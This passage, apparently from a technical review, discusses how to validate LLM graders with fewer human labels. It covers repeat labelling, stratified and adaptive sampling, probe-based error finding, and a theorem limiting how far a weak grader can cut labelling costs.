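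Some of these changes may be improvements, because a verdict can help the labeller notice something they missed. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) asked people and GPT-4o whether cited passages supported the sentences that cited them. People agreed with GPT-4o on 56% of cases when they worked from scratch and 72% when they saw its label, although the two groups of cases covered different topics. Another person then re-marked 537 of the disagreements from scratch, and matched GPT-4o on slightly more than half and the original human labeller on about a third. Some of the original labellers had overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage.

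Jain and colleagues had reference labels, so they could tell whether the AI's assistance helped raters or anchored them to its answers. Showing the AI's labels, explanations and confidence made people rely on it too much. Showing only its search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3% when raters with that help judged the 280 uncertain sentences and the AI's own verdicts were used for the rest. The benefit faded as raters gained practice, but the result supports showing labellers the evidence without the verdict, which requires no extra labels.

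### Remedies and their cost in labels

Random mistakes become less common when several people label each item independently. Suppose a team has 120 disputed items and each labeller has an error rate of 15%. If the first grader is really right on 80% of them, the cost and expected result are:

| Labellers per item | Total labels | Error rate of the final label | Measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
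| One | 120 | 15% | 71% |
| Two, and a third if they differ | about 271 | 6.1% | 76% |
| Three | 360 | 6.1% | 76% |
| Five | 600 | 2.7% | 78% |

Having a third person label an item only when the first two disagree gives the same labels as a majority vote of three people and saves a quarter of the work.

The table assumes that labellers make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for hard items. In Jain and colleagues' study, single crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time. A majority of five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time, but the actual majority was right only 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Using a more expert labeller may therefore help more than adding several labellers.

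If there are thousands of disputed items, repeating every label is wasteful. With two closely matched graders, and after correcting for a known 15% label error rate, labelling 600 items once gives a standard error of 2.9 points, while labelling 200 items three times gives 4.0 points. The team can label most items once and label a random subset twice to estimate the error rate e.

Extra labellers won't settle items on which both marks are defensible. For these, Guerdan and colleagues recommend a "maybe" option, with instructions to choose it whenever both marks are reasonable. In the example with 200 disputed answers, people would side with the lenient grader on 80, with the strict one on 40, and mark 80 "maybe". The team would get only 120 clear labels from the 200 it paid for, but it would learn that the result depends on how it treats the other 80. Without the instructions, people may hardly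 use the option. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' annotators chose "cannot decide" for only two of their 897 labels.

A team that already has forced choices doesn't have to relabel every item. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of rating on 100 items was enough to choose graders almost as well as with complete data, at least when raters behaved as their model assumed.

The team can also report the result under each reasonable reading of the rubric, as Knight and colleagues did when generic tips happened to contain the reference answer. People need to re-mark only the items that the readings treat differently, once for each additional reading. The sycophancy grader needs no new labels, because the existing votes can stand in for a strict and a loose standard. Its accuracy on the 297 responses is 85% if a response counts as sycophantic only when all three people say so, 92%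 if a majority is enough, and 93% if one person is enough.

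## How many human labels targeting saves

Labelling each disputed item two or three times is expensive, so a targeted check has to save enough labels elsewhere to make up for it. It usually does when the aim is to compare two graders, because people need to label only the fraction d of items on which the graders disagree. Most published experiments instead measure how reliable a grader is, what a system's true score is, or how many wrong answers a review finds. The savings on one of these tasks are a poor guide to the savings on the others.

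### Estimating how reliable a grader is

The largest reported savings come from research on search engines. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues used three collections of documents that people had already graded for relevance to search queries, on a scale of three or four grades. Three small language models graded the same documents. The researchers wanted to estimate each model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its grade and the human one. (With only two possible marks, this is one minus grader accuracy.) They simulated human labelling by revealing the existing human grades one at a time, and stopped once the 95% interval extended no more than 0.05 either side of the estimate.

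The baseline was a simple random sample. The alternative divided the documents into strata by the grade the model had given, and sampled each stratum in proportion to its size. The average number of human grades needed, with the random sample first, was:

| Collection | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC Robust 2004 | 451 → 337 | 1,045 → 246 | 824 → 257 |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 1,016 → 794 | 1,420 → 1,008 | 1,152 → 855 |
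| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 1,171 → 639 | 1,534 → 748 | 1,175 → 642 |

The savings range from 22% to 76%. Merlo and colleagues also stratified by the probability the model assigned to its chosen grade. In the best of well over 100 combinations of collection, model and strata, the number of labels then fell from 824 to 115, a saving of 86%.

Strata help this much only if the grader's errors depend heavily on the grade it gives. These graders were weak, with κ between 0.13 and 0.23, and stratifying saves fewer labels with a better one. The earlier grader that passed 900 of 1,000 answers was right on 95% of its passes and 80% of its fails. Stratifying by its verdict and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size would save about 3% of the labels needed to measure its accuracy. In the earlier design with 10,000 answers and a second scorer, Neyman allocation saves about 23%.

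The stratified estimate of mean absolute error is unbiased when the sample size is fixed in advance. But the simulation checked the interval after every label and stopped as soon as it looked narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this stopping rule, and a chance run of similar labels can end the sampling too early. The average estimates over ten runs are close to the true values, but they don't show how often a single interval missed the true value.

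Strata that help with one figure can hurt with another. For κ, the same strata saved up to 20% of labels on the two Deep Learning collections, but on Robust 2004 they increased the labels needed for Qwen from 950 to 1,512. The average estimate was 0.130, which missed the true κ of 0.211 by more than the 0.05 margin. Merlo and colleagues attribute this to the lopsided strata. The models had marked more than 85% of the documents irrelevant, and the formula for κ needs a fair number of labels from every stratum.

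With only 5 to 50 labels, an unbiased estimate can vary too much to be useful, so Unell and colleagues' method, Metric Match, accepts some bias in return for a smaller typical error. It draws 20 random sets of items and calculates how closely the grader's scores track those of other language models in each set. People then label the set in which this figure is closest to its value for all the items.

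The tests of Metric Match used five graders and 15 sets of human ratings, with 300 items from each set and 40 trials per combination. The goal was to estimate four measures of how well a grader's scores track people's, such as rank correlation. Metric Match's average error was 18.7% smaller than that of random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error. The two figures are consistent, because error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. On one medical dataset, 25 labels chosen by Metric Match were as useful as 50 chosen at random, which would save about $1,040 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

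These are averages, but a team runs its check only once. In single trials, Metric Match came closer to the truth than random selection only 53.8% of the time. With 50 labels, it did worse than random selection in more than half of the trials on two of the four measures. Unell and colleagues also warn against confusing reliability in this sense with accuracy. A grader can rank answers exactly as people do and still score them all too high.

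An earlier workshop paper, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025), tested seven ways of choosing items for the same purpose. The best case it reports is a 41% improvement over random sampling in the precision of the intraclass correlation, one of the same four measures.

### Setting each item's chance of review

Researchers estimating a system's score have worked harder to keep the estimate unbiased while choosing what people label. Fisch and colleagues developed a forerunner, stratified prediction-powered inference, which sets a labelling rate for each stratum. They show that stratifying never increases the large-sample variance of an estimated average compared with ordinary prediction-powered inference.

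Newer methods give each item its own chance of review. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers answers that arrive one at a time and are all marked by cheap graders. For each answer, the method calculates a chance of review, then draws a random number to decide whether a person labels it.

The best probability of choosing an answer for human labeling is proportional to σ, the standard deviation of its human label given everything known about the answer beforehand. This is Neyman allocation applied to single items. When the label is either accept or reject, σ is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the predicted chance that people would accept the answer.

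Nobody knows m or σ at the start, so the method selects answers for human review at a uniform rate until it has 30 labels. It then predicts both from the labels so far and updates the predictions as more arrive. Every answer always has at least a set minimum chance of being reviewed.

Suppose there are 10,000 answers and money for 200 labels. People would accept 98% of the answers in a group of 8,000 and half of those in the other 2,000, and the predictions match these rates. Then σ is 0.14 in the large group and 0.5 in the small one, so each answer has a 1.3% chance of review in the large group and a 4.7% chance in the small one. On average, 106 labels go to the large group and 94 to the small one. The standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for a random sample that uses the same predictions and 2.3 for a random sample that uses human labels alone. Matching the 1.5 points with human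 labels alone would take about 450 random labels.

The random draw protects the estimate when the graders are poor, because the team knows each answer's chance of review and can weight the labels by it. If the graders are all confident and wrong about answers with a 1 in 50 chance of review, people will still review about one in 50 of them, and each of those labels will count 50 times. If the team instead reviewed only the 200 answers its graders were least sure of, the confident mistakes would never be reviewed, and the human labels could not correct for them.

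Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations in which all the graders were too generous, made highly correlated errors, or failed together on about 8% of items. In each case, the 95% intervals still contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

These intervals also remain valid if the team checks them after every label and stops whenever it likes. Each possible value of the score has an imaginary gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that value each time a label arrives. If the value is true, the bets are fair, so the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The 95% interval consists of the values whose gamblers have less than $20.

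The experiments counted the labels needed for an interval ten points wide, or about five points either side. The rivals also used the graders' marks and also allowed stopping at any time:

| Data | Quantity estimated | Strongest rival | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Average human label | 734 | 620 |
| Chatbot Arena | How often DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with people's preferences | 1,100 | 870 |
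| AllSides | Average political leaning of news articles | 566 | 483 |
| Misinfo | Share of headlines that are misinformation | 742 | 616 |

The savings are between 15% and 21%, and they generally grow as the target interval narrows. The Chatbot Arena figure is the accuracy of a grader, and the last two figures describe collections of texts. None of the real datasets involves a system's benchmark score, but the same statistics apply.

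A simple random sample of 385 human labels, with no grader, gives an interval of at most five points either side if the team fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result only once. Every figure in the table is higher than 385. At this precision, being able to stop at any time adds more labels than the graders and the targeting together save.

A separate simulation used a fixed budget of about 2,000 labels and checked the result once, at the end. With targeted labels, the interval was 3.4 points wide, compared with 3.7 for random labels combined with the graders' marks. By the usual formula, human labels alone would give an interval of 4.4 points, and reaching 3.4 would take about 3,300 of them. Most of the gain over human labels alone comes from the graders' marks, and the rest comes from the choice of items and a better way of combining the marks.

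Gao and colleagues also changed only the rule for choosing items. Their learned rule saved 10.4% of the labels compared with giving every item the same chance of review. A rule based on the graders' uncertainty did about as well as uniform selection, and one based on disagreement among the graders did much worse.

Sampling by disagreement did badly because disagreement among graders is a poor measure of how hard the human label is to predict. Three graders can all pass an answer on which people would split evenly. The disagreement rule gives that answer a low chance of review, so its label gets a large weight if it is reviewed, which makes the estimate noisy. This result comes from one simulation, in which a fifth of the items had nearly unpredictable human labels, but it is a good reason not to estimate a score from a sample designed for comparing graders.

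### Finding wrong answers

A team correcting mistakes wants to know how many a fixed number of reviews will find. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own answers. The mistakes to find are wrong answers to the problems, not wrong verdicts. One way to choose answers for review is to take those the judging model gave the lowest probability of "yes, correct". The alternative is to use a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from the model's internal activations while it judges.

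With a budget to review 5% of the answers, the probe found more of the errors in all six tests. The last column gives the most that any method could find, since 5% of the answers can't include all the errors if more than 5% are wrong:

| Model and benchmark | Answers that are wrong | Errors found by the judge's score | Errors found by the probe | Most that 5% could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 26% | 49% | 82% |
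| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The gain ranges from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points, with a median of 7.4. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K it is 9.3 points, which means that reviewing about 66 of the 1,319 answers would uncover roughly 43 of the 107 errors instead of 33. In the last row, nearly every answer the probe selected was wrong, so the probe had little room to do better.

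The share of wrong answers among those that nobody reviews is

π₀ × (1 − R) / (1 − b),

where π₀ is the original share of wrong answers, R the share of errors found and b the share of answers reviewed. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe leaves 5.1% of the unreviewed answers wrong, and the judge's score leaves 5.9%.

The advantage on GSM8K disappeared for Gemma and Qwen once the budget reached 20%. The probe also has to learn from labelled answers, which here came from the benchmark's own training set. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one benchmark and used it on the other, it ranked answers worse than the judge's own score in five of six cases. The numerical precision and the limit on answer length also changed, so the change of subject matter may not be the only cause. A team with a new task would therefore have to collect training labels before the probe saved any.

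Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, go further and correct verdicts that nobody has reviewed. Their graders choose the better of two answers. The method uses a few human checks to learn which choices people would reverse, applies what it learns to similar comparisons, and asks people about unclear ones. On coding questions, the results were:

| Grader | Original accuracy | Best of four standard classifiers | AURA |
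|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 2,949 comparisons | 63.9% | 63.2% with 590 human checks | 67.2% with about 101 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8,884 comparisons | 53.7% | 59.2% with 1,777 human checks | 77.7% with about 279 |

For GPT-5.4, 101 checks led to about 97 more correct verdicts. Checking 101 random verdicts by hand would have fixed about 36.

Little of this improvement comes from choosing which comparisons people check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, AURA raised accuracy by 3.3 points when it chose the comparisons and 2.8 points when it drew them at random. When Zhang and colleagues didn't train AURA's main network, random selection did better, raising accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.2 when AURA chose. AURA also compares answers using a reward model, which is normally trained to predict what people prefer. That training could explain part of the improvement over a grader as weak as Qwen2.5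 7B.

Labels gathered to find errors can't also be used to measure accuracy. About 65% of the Qwen2.5 answers that the probe selected on GSM8K were wrong, compared with 8% of all the model's answers. Weighting the labels can't correct this bias, because the probe selected answers by rank and most had no chance of being reviewed.

### Why a weak grader can at best halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that using a grader cannot cut the human labels needed to estimate a system's score by more than half, however many verdicts the grader supplies. The proof assumes that the estimation method is unbiased, marks are "correct" or "incorrect", people label a random sample, and the grader's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score.

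If a share b of the answers is correct, a grader that passes every answer has accuracy b. A real grader differs from it only on the answers it fails, gaining accuracy for each wrong answer it catches and losing accuracy for each correct answer it rejects. So if a real grader is no more accurate than b, at least half of the answers it fails must be correct.

So people would accept at least half of the answers the grader failed, and also at least half of those it passed, since its overall accuracy is at least 50%. In a group where people accept a share p of at least one half, the variance of their labels is p(1 − p), which is at least (1 − p)/2. Averaged over the two groups, the variance is at least (1 − b)/2. Without the grader, it is b(1 − b). Dividing b(1 − b) by (1 − b)/2 gives 2b, so each label used with the grader is worth at most 2b labels without it, which is less than two. Dorner and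 colleagues prove that no unbiased method does better than prediction-powered inference with the best λ. When the grader gives only two verdicts, that method is equivalent to treating the verdicts as strata.

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the grader makes 100 errors. The most useful such grader catches all 100 wrong answers and rejects 100 right ones, which makes each human label worth 1.8 labels used without the grader. If the grader instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, each label is worth 1.25. In general, a label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels.

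Dorner and colleagues' experiments used models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where the grader's own answers served as the key, the factor stayed below two, often well below, unless a leading model graded a far weaker one. Letting the grader give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the factor, but only to slightly above two for a system about five points less accurate than the grader.

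The condition is likely to hold when a new system is better than the model grading it and there is no reference answer. It often fails when the grader has a good reference answer and the questions are hard. On LED-BENCH, where the leading systems score about 47%, each label would be worth about five if the grader were right on 95% of its passes and 95% of its fails. Even a grader that is more accurate than the system can save less than half of the labels. In the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the grader was right 80% of the time and the system 50%, but each label was worth only 1.6.

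Choosing which answers people label can exceed the limit, because the theorem assumes a random sample. In the example with 8,000 near-certain answers, the system's true score is 88.4%. A grader that failed the 2,000 doubtful answers would also be right 88.4% of the time, so the theorem's condition holds. Each random label combined with the predictions is worth about 1.5 random labels used alone, while each chosen label is worth about 2.2. Real gains may be smaller, since when Dorner and colleagues tested stratified prediction-powered inference on leading models, it rarely did more than twice as well as ordinary stratified sampling.

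The same reasoning applies to measuring a grader's accuracy. When there are only two possible marks and the sample is divided among strata in proportion to their size, stratifying can save at most half of the labels, unless the grader is wrong more than half the time in at least one stratum. Merlo and colleagues report larger savings, but for graded relevance, where the size of an error also counts.

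The theorem applies directly if the strata come from a second scorer. Suppose we take the second scorer's agreement with the grader as a sign that the grader is right, and disagreement as a sign that it is wrong. This sign is correct exactly as often as the second scorer is right. A second scorer no more accurate than the grader can therefore at best halve the number of human labels on randomly sampled items needed to measure the grader's accuracy. The theorem doesn't limit how many labels we can save by checking only disagreements when we compare the accuracy of the two scorers.
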